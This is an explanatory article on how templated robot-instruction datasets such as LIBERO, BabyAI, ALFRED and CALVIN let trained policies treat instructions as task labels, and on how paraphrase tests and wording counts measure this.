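# How templated instruction datasets let policies treat instructions as task identifiers

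## What does it mean to treat an instruction as a task identifier?

Researchers usually train robots and simulated agents to follow instructions in ordinary language by pairing each recorded example of a task with a sentence that names the task. In many of these datasets, the sentences come from an instruction template, a fixed pattern with slots such as "pick up the [colour] [object]", or each task has one sentence that never varies. An agent trained on such data can score well by using the sentence only to identify which of the known tasks someone wants. It may then fail when a person asks for the same thing in other words. Researchers have studied how often this happens and how much the narrow wording contributes, in systems ranging from early grid-world agents to the robot models of 2026.

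### Policies, demonstrations and text encoders

A policy is the trained function that chooses an agent's next action. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) write it as *a* = π(*o*, *c*). The observation *o* is usually one or more camera images, *c* is the instruction, and *a* is the action, such as a small movement of a robot arm.

Such policies mostly learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and the recording of what the cameras saw and what the arm did is a demonstration. Training then adjusts the policy until its output at each recorded moment comes close to the recorded action, a method called behavioural cloning. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark whose 130 simulated manipulation tasks many later studies reuse, supplies 50 demonstrations for each task. Its training objective averages,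 over all tasks and time steps, the error between the recorded action *a*ₜ and the policy's output π(*o*₁…*o*ₜ; *T*). Here *T* stands for the task, and the sentence serves only to convey it. The paper even calls the encoded sentence the "task embedding".

The model does this encoding with a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Some policies keep the text encoder separate from the rest of the model. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the encoder never receives the images, so the robot can compute the embedding once and reuse it until a new command arrives. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers instead start from a vision-language model already trained on billions of image-text pairs from the web, attach a part that outputs actions, and train the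 result further on demonstrations (*Physical AI*, 2026).

Both designs are meant to give the robot some knowledge of language that the demonstrations never taught it. For example, Karnik and colleagues write that a policy trained only with the instruction "Turn off the light" should also carry out "Shut off the LED light".

### The sentence as a label

A policy that treats instructions as task identifiers uses each instruction only as a label to tell one task from another. If a robot can perform ten kitchen tasks and turning on the stove is number 7, such a policy treats "turn on the stove" just as it would treat "task 7", as a label that differs from nine others. An English speaker would need the list to understand "task 7", but would know without it that "fire up the stove" means the same as "turn on the stove". The policy doesn't use the word "stove" to connect the two phrases, so there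 is no more reason to expect it to respond correctly to "fire up the stove" than to "task 43".

The policy has the form π(*o*, *c*) = *f*(*o*, *k*(*c*)), where *k*(*c*) is a whole number from 1 to 10. The words of the instruction affect the policy's output only by determining this number. Whatever the policy has learned about stoves, such as where the knob is and which way it turns, is in *f* and linked to the number 7.

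Researchers have deliberately built policies that receive a task identifier instead of a real instruction. *MINERVA* (2026) describes a very small policy for LIBERO that has no language encoder and receives only a task number. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues replace the instruction with a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single one in the task's position. Liu and colleagues keep the text encoder but feed it strings such as "Task 5". These policies are useful points of comparison, because a policy that reads sentences should be able to do something that a policy given only an identifier cannot.

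Roboticists also apply the term to their field's ordinary systems. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) review a line of language-conditioned policies, including the early VLAs RT-2 and OpenVLA. They write that in most of these policies "language serves primarily as a *task identifier*", and give "pick up the apple" as an example. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) similarly describes language in many existing VLAs as mainly setting the goal.

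Kim and colleagues contrast short task labels with dense descriptions of the motion, the scene and the pose of the arm, and they object that a short label leaves all of that out. The stronger claim, that a number would have served the policy just as well as the words, needs tests, because a policy could take only the goal from a sentence and still understand every reasonable way of stating that goal.

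### Ignoring, recognising and following

A policy may ignore the instruction and choose its actions from the observation alone. *LangForce* (2026) writes this as *p*(*a* | *v*), the probability of an action *a* given only what the camera shows, *v*. A policy that uses language would instead be π(*a* | *v*, ℓ), where ℓ is the instruction. If a certain arrangement of bowls and plates always came with the same task in training, the policy can identify the task from the image alone.

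Or the policy may recognise only familiar wordings. Language then steers it to different tasks, but only when the instruction matches or closely resembles one from training.

A policy that follows an instruction's meaning performs the task under any wording that a competent speaker would understand as a request for it, and it changes its behaviour when asked for something different.

Two kinds of altered instruction help tell these cases apart. A paraphrase, such as "fire up the stove", changes the words but keeps the task and the scene. A counterfactual instruction asks for a different feasible task in the same scene. For example, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) changes "Put the pear…" to "Put the peach…" without moving the objects on the table.

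| The policy | Paraphrase: same task, same scene, new words | Counterfactual: new task, same scene, familiar words |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the instruction | No change in behaviour; it succeeds wherever the scene gives the task away | It carries on with the task that usually goes with the scene |
| recognises only familiar wordings | It succeeds close to the training wording; further away it does some other task, or none | It switches to the new task |
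| follows the meaning | It succeeds | It switches to the new task, and would do so in new words too |

When the scene alone reveals the task, a policy that never reads its instruction passes every paraphrase test, so a high score there is no evidence of understanding. Counterfactual instructions would catch that policy, but they can miss one that has memorised its instructions. A policy that has memorised ten sentences will switch correctly from "turn on the stove" to "open the drawer", and the test won't show that it fails without those exact sentences.

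One remedy is to reword instructions in scenes where the image doesn't indicate which task to do. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with LIBERO-Goal, a part of LIBERO whose ten tasks all begin from the same state. If the ten instructions come equally often, a policy that ignores them can complete at most one in ten on average. A high score with the training wording therefore shows that the policy does not ignore the instructions, and any drop with new wording has to do with the wording. *InstructMove* (2026) builds what it calls text-indispensable scenes on a similar principle.

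A policy can fall in different rows of the table in different kinds of scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trained a single policy on two kinds of scene. It completed the instructed task on 98% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, and on none where the instruction conflicted with the task the layout identified. So "ignores the instruction" describes a policy's behavior in one kind of scene, and the same policy may use the instruction in another.

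A policy can also react to language without following it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes random sentences in its test to show this. A policy that strictly ignored its instruction would perform equally well if the instruction were replaced with a random sentence. The policies tested did worse with random sentences, but when a valid instruction named a different object in view, they mostly kept reaching for the old one. The instruction therefore had some effect on their actions but did not determine which object they reached for.

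### Degrees of lookup

A policy that "recognises only familiar wordings" could behave in a range of ways. The strictest version is a lookup table with one entry per exact sentence, in which "turn on the stove" has an entry and "please turn on the stove" has none. A neural network with a text encoder is unlikely to be quite this strict, because every sentence gets an embedding and the policy always outputs some action, with no way to report a missing entry. An unfamiliar instruction may therefore lead to the right task, a different known task performed competently, or a movement that belongs to no task.

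A policy could also perform a looser form of lookup by dividing the embedding space into ten regions, one for each task. Text encoders tend to place similar sentences near one another, so "switch on the stove" probably falls in the same region as "turn on the stove". "Fire up the stove" may not, depending on where the encoder places it and where the boundary happened to end up after training.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the sentence embeddings in their experiments worked as a bag of words, a collection of words without regard to order, which was enough to tell the tasks apart. "Turn on the stove" shares three words with "put the bowl on the stove", which is a different task, but only "the" with "initiate the hotplate", one of its paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. A policy that judged similarity by shared words would therefore rate the different task as closer than the paraphrase.

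A policy can also look up each slot separately. A template with three verbs, six colours and four objects generates 72 sentences, but such a policy needs only thirteen entries, and it can carry out "push the green key" even if that combination never occurred in training. This is a real ability, and the policy would score perfectly on a test made of new combinations of old words. It would still fail on "shove the emerald key", because it has no entry for "shove" or "emerald".

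Robot instructions are easy to treat as task identifiers. In LIBERO-Para, Kim and colleagues observe that these instructions often have the form "[ACT] the [OBJ]" and that a few words usually determine the behaviour. They therefore reword the action and the object separately, so that failures can be traced to one or the other.

A slot-reading policy arguably understands "green" in part. It has to connect the word with green things in the camera image, which is more than a bare task number requires, but it does not connect "green" with the other words a person might use for the same colour.

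If each region is broad enough that every sensible rewording of a known task lands in the right one, then looking up the task and understanding the sentence produce the same behaviour on known tasks. The behaviour differs only when someone asks for something new. Sun and colleagues test with paraphrases held out of training, and they note that no trial asks for an object, a task or a combination missing from the demonstrations. Success in such a test means that the policy can pick out the right task from unfamiliar words. That may be enough for a robot with a fixed list of chores.

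### What makes a rewording test fair

A failure on "fire up the stove" is evidence that a policy understands language poorly only if the policy can turn on the stove when given the training wording. Otherwise, the cause may be a poor grip or a bad camera angle. The tester should first measure the success rate, the share of trials in which the policy completes the task, with the training wording, and then change only the wording. Karnik and colleagues require that the instructed task be achievable in the robot's current surroundings (an instruction to push a table needs a table) and within the range of tasks the robot has trained on.

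Counterfactual instructions need the same care, since a robot may fail to fetch the newly named object only because it cannot pick it up. Jiang and colleagues choose alternative objects that are visible and within reach, and in simulation they use only objects that also occur in the training set. They record which object the arm reaches for separately from whether it completes the task, because a robot that reaches for the peach and drops it has still understood which fruit was wanted.

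The score under the training wording gives a ceiling, but a floor is also needed. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026), which adds Greek to a robot policy, compares its results with an "instruction-blind floor", the level expected from a policy that ignores the instruction. A policy might succeed in 90% of trials under the training wording and 60% under paraphrases. If the floor is 10%, the policy has kept 50 of its 80 points of advantage over a blind one. If the floor is 55%, it has kept only 5 of 35 points, and its 60% success rate comes almost entirely from the scene.

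Finally, the new wording has to be a request for the same thing, and whether it is can depend on the scene. In an example from Karnik and colleagues, "Pick up the stuff on the table" means the same as "pick up a coke can" only when the can is the sole object there. LIBERO-Para contains hints such as "The stove is still off", which most people in a kitchen would take as a request but some might take as a remark. We therefore learn much less about a policy when it fails on the hint than when it fails on "turn on the cooktop", so an average over all rewordings is hard to interpret without knowing which ones the policy failed on.

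## Where do the instructions in these datasets come from?

Whether a wording is new to a policy depends on the sentences in its training data. Researchers have obtained these sentences in very different ways, and some datasets rely on a few fixed templates much more than others. LIBERO has one sentence per task. For ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores, crowd workers wrote more than 25,000 instructions in their own words. The datasets behind many current robot policies fall between these two, and some are very close to LIBERO.

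### Sentences that a program writes

BabyAI is a series of 19 levels in a two-dimensional grid world, where an agent moves through rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) used a grammar to define an artificial subset of English instead of using natural language, because they wanted full control over what each instruction means and as many instructions as training might require. The grammar's rules list the options for each part of a sentence, and a program forms an instruction by picking one option at every rule.

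| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Sentence | one group; "[group], then [group]"; "[group] after you [group]" |
| Group | one clause; "[clause] and [clause]" |
| Clause | "go to [any object]"; "pick up [ball, box or key]"; "open [door]"; "put [ball, box or key] next to [any object]" |
| Object | article + colour + type + location |
| Article | the; a |
| Colour | red; green; blue; purple; yellow; grey; or nothing |
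| Type | door; ball; box; key |
| Location | on your left; on your right; in front of you; behind you; or nothing |

The agent can receive four kinds of command: go to something, pick it up, open it, or put it next to something else. "Open the yellow door and go to the key behind you" combines two of them.

The grammar generates 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. To see where such a number comes from, start with the descriptions of objects. Two articles, seven colour options (six colours or none) and five location options make 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each type of object. The clauses then add up as follows:

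- "go to" any object: 4 × 70 = 280
- "pick up" a ball, box or key: 3 × 70 = 210
- "open" a door: 70
- "put" a ball, box or key "next to" any object: 210 × 280 = 58,800

That makes *C* = 59,360 clauses. A group is one or two clauses, so there are *G* = *C* + *C*² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹ groups. A sentence is one group, or two groups joined in one of two ways, so there are *G* + 2*G*² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹ sentences.

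More than 99.99% of these instructions consist of four clauses joined together. Without "put", there are only 560 single commands. The language has 31 words. Adding a seventh colour would nearly triple the total number of instructions, to about 7.2 × 10¹⁹, but the agent would have only one new word to learn, and there would still be only one way to say "pick up".

Some BabyAI instructions have the same meaning. "A, then B" is equivalent to "B after you A", and the two clauses around "and" can be swapped, so an instruction with four clauses has eight versions. Descriptions can also omit details. If a room contains one ball, which is red and directly to the agent's left, 8 of the 70 ball descriptions fit it, from "a ball" to "the red ball on your left". But all eight instructions to pick it up begin with "pick up", and no BabyAI instruction contains "grab", "fetch" or "take".

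Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues present their grammar as an advance on instruction templates because it gives a definite meaning to every sentence it can produce. A program can then check whether the agent has carried out the instruction. The wording is still close to that of templates, since each clause follows one of four fixed patterns with slots. A second program, which demonstrates the tasks, receives each instruction as a tree of its parts, so only the learner has to work from the English sentence.

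LIBERO's instructions also come from templates, but these templates are based on descriptions of everyday activities. Liu and colleagues took the descriptions from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos, and condensed them into common templates such as "Open …". They filled these with objects available in their simulator, which gave instructions such as "Open the drawer of the cabinet". For each instruction, they then chose a suitable scene, set out the objects, and wrote the goal as conditions the simulator can check, such as the drawer being open or one object being inside another.

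All 50 demonstrations of a task share the same instruction. Because that instruction is part of the task, a policy is tested with the same wording it was trained on, and studies of paraphrases, such as LIBERO-Para, have to supply their own.

Instructions within a suite can be very similar. In all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the robot places a bowl on a plate. Each scene contains two identical bowls, and the tasks differ only in where the correct bowl starts. A policy has to use the words for that position, or something correlated with them, but can ignore the rest of the instruction.

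RLBench, another simulated benchmark for robot arms, has slightly more varied instructions. Karnik and colleagues used 18 of its tasks and report three to six template-based instructions for each, or 54 to 108 in total. One instruction for closing a jar is "pick up the lid from the table and put it on the white jar". Unlike LIBERO, RLBench therefore gives a policy some evidence during training that different sentences can describe the same task.

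### Sentences that people write for a recording

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) builds its tasks from templates but uses free-form language for its instructions. It defines seven types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The parameters of each type are the object, its destination, the room and, for one type, a second object on which to stack the first. For example, a task might be to heat a potato and put it on the counter top in kitchen 8. There are 2,685 combinations of task type and parameters. For each one, a planning program with full knowledge of the simulated room generated three demonstrations from different starting positions, making 8,055 in all.

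Crowd workers wrote the instructions after the demonstrations had been made. They watched a video of each demonstration, divided into segments, and wrote instructions for a "smart robot". Each worker wrote one sentence per segment and a goal that summed up the whole, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker." At least three people described each demonstration, which produced 25,743 directives, each with a goal and its steps.

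Other workers, who did not see the video, then compared the three directives for each demonstration. If a majority picked one as describing different actions from the other two, the researchers discarded it and had someone else write a replacement. The rejected directives that Shridhar and colleagues describe had real mistakes, such as "egg" where the video showed a potato, or a turn in the wrong direction, though a check like this could also remove wordings that are merely unusual.

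A policy trained on ALFRED sees instructions that were not generated from templates, and is tested on demonstrations whose instructions do not appear in training. But the tasks still have only a few parameters, so a model might be able to reduce each instruction to values for those parameters.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) returns to templated instructions. It recreates ALFRED's rooms as text games, in which an agent can practise a task in words before attempting it in the visual simulator. It keeps six of the seven task types and gives the agent only the goal, without step-by-step instructions. For training, a program writes that goal by choosing one of two templates with equal probability.

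| Task type | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a [object] in [place] | put some [object] on [place] |
| Examine in light | look at [object] under the [lamp] | examine the [object] with the [lamp] |
| Clean and place | put a clean [object] in [place] | clean some [object] and put it in [place] |
| Heat and place | put a hot [object] in [place] | heat some [object] and put it in [place] |
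| Cool and place | put a cool [object] in [place] | cool some [object] and put it in [place] |
| Pick two and place | put two [object] in [place] | find two [object] and put them in [place] |

The instructions here come from twelve fixed templates, which contain seven verbs: put, look, examine, clean, heat, cool and find. The slots hold the simulator's names for objects, written as single words, so one goal reads "find two remotecontrol and put them in armchair".

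For some of their tests, the researchers instead used goals written by people. These contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occur in the templated goals. The new verbs include "take", "wash", "chill" and "microwave", which are ordinary ways of asking for something in the table. Some of the new nouns are real alternatives, such as "refrigerator" and "couch". Others are misspellings, such as "cheair", or words like "remote", "control", "alarm" and "clock", which apparently count as new because people put a space where the simulator has none. An agent may therefore fail on the human goals because of a space or a typing error, which is much less interesting than failing because it doesn't know that "wash" means "clean".

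### Sentences that software attaches to a recording

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured blocks. Its instructions combine human wording with automatic labelling. Three people steered the arm for about 24 hours in total. They had no set tasks and were told only to explore without dropping objects from the table, so the recordings initially had no instructions attached.

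To add them, the researchers defined 34 tasks by their effect on the desk. The drawer counts as open, for example, if it has moved out by at least 10 centimetres. They also collected a set of sentences for each task from crowd workers. The labelling then works as follows:

1. The software takes a random stretch of 64 frames from the recordings.
2. It compares the state of the desk in the first and last frames, and checks whether one of the 34 tasks has been completed in between.
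3. It rejects the stretch if any task was already complete in the first half, so that a labelled example includes the arm's approach.
4. It draws one sentence at random from the set for that task and attaches it to the stretch.

This produced about 20,000 labels, but they cover only 1% of the recorded data. The labels reuse a much smaller set of sentences. Mees and colleagues report over 400 in their main text and 389 distinct ones in their appendix, or between 11 and 12 wordings for each of the 34 tasks. On average, each sentence labels about 50 different stretches of recording. Karnik and colleagues count about 15 wordings per task because they divide 400 sentences by 27 tasks instead of 34.

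The sentences vary in a way that BabyAI's do not. For the same task, one person wrote "rotate the red block 90 degrees to the right" and another wrote "turn the red block right". The instructions for moving the sliding door include "slide the door to the left" and a longer version in which the robot first grasps the handle.

But no one wrote these sentences about a particular recording. The software counts any clockwise turn of more than 60 degrees as a rotation to the right, then picks a sentence at random. A turn of 65 degrees can therefore get a sentence that says "90 degrees", and a turn of exactly 90 can get one that doesn't. Within a task, the wording carries no information about the movement. This is useful if the aim is to teach a policy that several sentences are interchangeable, but it also means that the policy gains nothing from attending to the details that differ between them.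 In ALFRED, by contrast, a worker who writes "turn left" has just seen the agent turn left.

The figure of 11 to 12 may also overstate the variety. Of the 34 tasks, 21 are seven actions repeated for the red, blue and pink blocks, and Mees and colleagues say that the blocks have similar instructions. If most of the wordings for "push the red block left" recur with another colour, the policy sees fewer than 389 sentence patterns.

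CALVIN's official test uses sentences held out of training, described as novel ways of asking for the same tasks. Unlike LIBERO, it therefore tests paraphrases to some extent by default. The difficulty depends on how many test sentences there are and how much they differ from the training sentences, and Mees and colleagues do not give a number per task. If each task had only one, a policy's whole score would depend on 34 sentences.

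### Counting the sentences in robot datasets

Developers train many VLAs on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many separate projects. Its documentation mostly covers the variety of robots, objects and scenes, with little about language. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the instructions in four Open X-Embodiment datasets, and in LIBERO and ALFRED for comparison. The four are RT-1, which consists mainly of kitchen tasks; Bridge, which covers a wider range of household scenes; TacoPlay, which contains free play similar to CALVIN's; and Language Table, in which people direct a robot that pushes blocks around a table.

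| Dataset | Sentences in total | Distinct sentences | Distinct share | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.72% | 79 |
| Bridge | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |

(The totals are rounded. ALFRED's are not quite consistent, since 126,005 out of 162,000 would be about 78%. Its total is much higher than 25,743 because each directive contains several sentences.)

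RT-1's instructions use a vocabulary of 49 words. Six are verbs: pick, open, close, move, place and knock. Most of the others name things in the kitchen, such as "sponge", "jalapeno" and "redbull", or positions, such as "near" and "top". An ordinary request like "pick up the banana" contains two words that never occur in RT-1's instructions, "up" and "the".

Even these few words appear only in some combinations. Wanna and colleagues found that the RT-1 instructions often have the robot pick a banana but never move one, and that "knock" goes mostly with cans. When an object appears with only one verb, the policy can infer the action from the noun alone.

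Bridge shows that a dataset of robot recordings can include the varied wording that BabyAI and RT-1 lack. Its instructions include "pick the carrot and place it inside the stainless steel pot" and, for a strawberry, "put it into the stainless pot". The annotators also used different names for the same food, calling an eggplant a "brinjal" or a "brezzela" and broccoli "purkoli".

LIBERO has fewer distinct sentences than tasks. It has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, which matches the 6,500 sentences in the audit, but only 112 of those sentences are distinct. With one sentence per task, at least 18 tasks share their wording with another task. Across the whole benchmark, the sentence alone therefore does not always identify the task, and the policy needs the image to distinguish tasks that have the same instruction.

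### Why the share of distinct sentences misleads

Wanna and colleagues highlight that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the VLA datasets are distinct. This percentage depends on both how varied the commands are and how many times each task was recorded. They explain that it is low largely because one command goes with many recordings of the same task.

LIBERO has one sentence and 50 demonstrations per task, so its share of distinct instructions cannot exceed 1 in 50, or 2%. If Liu and colleagues had recorded only five demonstrations of each task, the share would have been about 17%. The policy would have had fewer arm movements to learn from, but the language would have been just as narrow, with the same 112 sentences.

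The share can also make very different datasets look alike. Language Table and LIBERO have almost the same share, 1.81% and 1.72%, although Language Table has more than a thousand times as many distinct sentences and nearly twelve times as many words. RT-1's share is about a hundredth of LIBERO's, even though RT-1 has five times as many distinct sentences. Storing the instruction again at every time step of a recording, and counting the copies, would lower the share further even though the instructions stayed the same.

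The audit also reports a compression ratio, the factor by which a standard program, gzip, shrinks the text. The ratio is 118 for RT-1, 135 for LIBERO and 5.9 for ALFRED. This measure has a similar weakness because gzip stores repeated passages once, so a file with many copies of each command will shrink a great deal, however varied the commands are.

Comparing random pairs of sentences avoids the copies, but it mostly measures how much the language varies between tasks, while a paraphrase test depends on the variation within each task. The audit compares pairs using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two sentences share in the same order, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sentences. The average for random pairs is 0.19 in RT-1 and 0.21 in ALFRED, so by this measure RT-1's language is slightly more varied than that of ALFRED's crowd workers. This is likely because two random commands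 usually concern different objects and actions, so they share few words even if there is only one way of asking for each task.

Wanna and colleagues did a more informative analysis with text encoders. They computed an embedding for each sentence and counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the differences between the embeddings. With one common encoder, the count is 33 for RT-1, 34 for LIBERO and 159 for ALFRED. It is 125 for Bridge but only 86 for Language Table, which has eleven times as many sentences as Bridge. Across the datasets, the count follows vocabulary size much more closely than it follows the number of distinct commands. As in BabyAI, recombining a modest number of words can produce a great many sentences, which the text encoder will place in a fairly narrow part of its space.

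### Wordings per task

The most useful count for the question of task identifiers is wordings per task, the number of distinct sentences a dataset uses for one task. Recording more demonstrations with the same sentences doesn't change this count, and adding a new task doesn't raise it. If the count is one, the instructions contain no examples from which the policy could learn that two sentences can mean the same thing.

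| Dataset | What counts as one task | Wordings per task | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | a command for particular objects | 1, apart from changes of order and omitted details | a grammar |
| LIBERO | one of 130 tasks | 1 | a program, from templates |
| ALFWorld (training) | a task type with its object and place | 2 | a program, from templates |
| RLBench | one of 18 tasks | 3 to 6 | a program, from templates |
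| CALVIN | one of 34 tasks | 11 to 12 | crowd workers |
| ALFRED | one of 2,685 settings | about 9.6 | crowd workers |

The ranking depends on how a task is defined. ALFRED's 9.6 is the number of directives divided by the number of settings. It applies best to the goals, because the three demonstrations of a setting start from different positions and so require different steps. Counting only ALFRED's seven task types would give nearly 3,700 directives per type, but most of those would not be paraphrases of one another because they ask for different objects in different rooms.

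The audit doesn't report the number of tasks in the robot datasets, so this figure can't be calculated directly from it. For RT-1, the word list suggests a figure close to one, because the six verbs differ so much in meaning that they leave hardly any room for synonyms. For Language Table, the count is hard to define because people gave open-ended directions such as "slightly move the red circle below the red star", and it is unclear whether the same direction without "slightly" would be a paraphrase or a different task.

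The count also doesn't measure how much the wordings differ. ALFWorld has two wordings for heating a potato, "put a hot potato in fridge" and "heat some potato and put it in fridge", which share most of their words. Two ALFRED workers might describe the same chore using almost none of the same nouns or verbs. Learning to treat the two ALFWorld wordings alike does little to prepare a policy for descriptions that different, and a dataset with three very different wordings could plausibly prepare it better than one with a dozen similar ones.

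## Why can training succeed without the words being understood?

A policy trained with one sentence per task can reach the lowest possible training error without learning how to respond to any other sentence. This follows from the way behavioural cloning measures error, as an average over all recorded moments:

*L*(π) = (1/*N*) Σ *d*(π(*o*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ)

As before, *o*, *c* and *a* are the observation, the instruction and the action. *N* is the number of recorded moments, and *d* measures how far the policy's output is from the recorded action. In a LIBERO suite of ten tasks, *c*ᵢ takes at most ten different values. "Fire up the stove" is not one of them, so the policy's output for that sentence is not in the sum. Two policies that behave identically on the training sentences have the same loss, even if they differ on every other sentence.

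### What the data leave open

Suppose again that a policy has the form π(*o*, *c*) = *f*(*o*, *k*(*c*)), where *k* now assigns one of ten tasks to every possible sentence. If no two tasks share a training sentence, *k* can give each training sentence its correct task, and its values for other sentences don't affect the training loss. For a hundred new requests, each for one of the ten tasks, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. All of them fit the training data equally well, but only one is correct for all hundred requests.

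Researchers could swap two instructions throughout the dataset, so that every demonstration of turning on the stove is paired with "open the drawer" and every demonstration of opening the drawer with "turn on the stove". A policy that uses sentences as labels would fit the swapped data as well as the original. Low training loss is therefore not evidence that a policy has connected the word "stove" with stoves.

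Some tasks in LIBERO share a sentence, so the policy also needs the image to tell them apart, and *k*(*c*) becomes *k*(*o*, *c*). Training still doesn't determine the value of *k* for a new sentence. This is also true of datasets with several wordings per task. CALVIN's 389 sentences rule out any *k* that maps two wordings of one task to different tasks, but a lookup table with 389 entries would fit them all without assigning a task to any new sentence.

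Researchers often set some demonstrations aside to check that a policy hasn't merely memorised its training examples. If those demonstrations use the same ten sentences, the check won't reveal that the policy treats instructions as task identifiers. Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards for completed tasks, doesn't help either, because the rewards also depend only on what the agent does under the instructions it receives.

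No finite dataset determines how a network should respond to new inputs, but neural networks often handle them well. A network that recognises cats in new pictures has typically trained on thousands of different cat pictures, which provide evidence about which differences between pictures matter. In LIBERO, the 50 demonstrations of a task provide some evidence of this kind about images and arm movements, but none about wording, because every demonstration uses the same instruction.

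The argument establishes only what training permits. Which of the possible functions a network learns depends on its design, starting weights and training method. Wanna and colleagues suspect that repetitive instructions push VLAs towards memorisation. They point out that duplicated text is associated with more memorisation in language models, and that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. They did not train any policies to test this hypothesis.

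### New combinations and new words

An agent trained on instructions drawn evenly from BabyAI's whole grammar would almost never receive the same one twice, so a table of whole sentences would be useless to it. The obvious alternative is to look up each slot separately:

*k*(*c*) = (*v*(verb), *w*(colour), *t*(type))

After enough examples with "pick up", "green" and "key", the loss has in effect fixed the values of *v*("pick up"), *w*("green") and *t*("key"), so training doesn't need an example that combines them. But the grammar never generates "grab", so no term in the loss contains *v*("grab"), however many instructions are generated.

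A policy can also fail on new combinations of words if the words don't vary independently in the training data, as with the bananas in RT-1. A policy that always takes the action from the verb fits such data, but so does one that takes the action from the noun when the noun is "banana". The two policies act differently when told to "move the banana".

In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on 100 tasks, with one command per task, then tested it on real robots with commands for 29 tasks it had never practised. Most of these combined objects and actions from two separate groups of training tasks. With four or five other objects on the table, the policy succeeded in 32% of trials, compared with 40% on a set of training tasks. It succeeded at "place grapes in red bowl" 75% of the time and never at "wipe tray with sponge", but even in failed attempts the arm usually moved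 towards the right objects. The policy could have done this by reading the slots in each command, but not by storing 100 whole sentences as unrelated labels. Because the new commands have the same simple verb-and-noun form as the old ones, the result doesn't show whether "fetch" would have worked in place of "pick up".

### An example with three sentences

A rule can be perfect on its training sentences and still get a paraphrase wrong. Suppose a robot has learned three tasks, each from one sentence, and someone in Britain asks it to "put the hob on", meaning to turn on the stove. The rule picks the training sentence most similar to the request, where similarity is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

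| Training sentence | Words shared with "put the hob on" | Distinct words in both | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn on the stove | on, the | 6 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |
| put the bowl on the stove | put, the, on | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| open the middle drawer of the cabinet | the | 9 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

The robot therefore puts the bowl on the stove. Yet the rule makes no mistakes on the three training sentences, because each has a similarity of 1 with itself and less with the other two.

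Adding a dictionary entry that makes "hob" equivalent to "stove" doesn't solve the problem. "Put the stove on" shares three of five distinct words with "turn on the stove", but four of five with "put the bowl on the stove", so the rule still picks the bowl task, with a score of 0.8 against 0.6. The rule would also have to treat "put … on" as a unit that can mean "switch on", which it can't do because it ignores word order.

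This example is only an illustration. No policy discussed here chooses tasks by counting shared words, and text encoders use far more information than that. How much of that information affects the robot's actions depends on where the encoder comes from and what happens to it during training.

### How the text encoder changes the problem

The simplest text encoder learns its word vectors from scratch. Each word starts with a random list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists only for words that occur in the instructions. If "hob" never occurs, its list stays random. *LANCON-LEARN* (Silva, Moorman and colleagues, 2022) compared vectors learned from scratch with GloVe vectors, which are learned from large amounts of ordinary text and place words with similar uses near one another. The test used a simulated robot that learned ten tasks with five sentences each. In imitation learning, success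 on the training tasks was 66% with GloVe and 53.9% with vectors learned from scratch, a gap of only 12 points, but on a new task, pushing a ball into a goal, it was 70% with GloVe and 8% without. Silva and colleagues attribute such failures to words like "ball", which had not occurred in training.

A frozen pretrained sentence encoder avoids this problem because it has already learned from ordinary text, and developers leave its weights unchanged while the policy trains. BC-Z uses one that turns any sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. The embedding for "fire up the stove" may be close to the one for "turn on the stove". But the rest of the policy still has to turn that embedding into movements, and it was trained on only a few embeddings.

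LIBERO's policies get sentence embeddings of 768 numbers from BERT, a widely used language model. The embeddings of ten training sentences span at most ten independent directions, which leaves at least 758 in which none of them has any component. If the policy first multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights, plain gradient descent never changes how the matrix maps those remaining directions, which is usually set at random when training begins. A paraphrase's embedding will probably have some component in them, and the effect on the robot's movement could be small or large.

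In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a simulated room on template instructions such as "Find a flag", then tested it on synonyms such as "Find a banner". The agent reached about 90% on the template instructions for this task with every text encoder they tried, but the encoders differed on the new wording. Those using pretrained vectors for single words handled some synonyms, such as "vehicle" for "car", but failed when several words changed, as from "Put the dish on the tray" to "Put a plate on the container". Encoders based on the full BERT model, which adjusts each word's representation to the words around it, handled both kinds of change to some degree.

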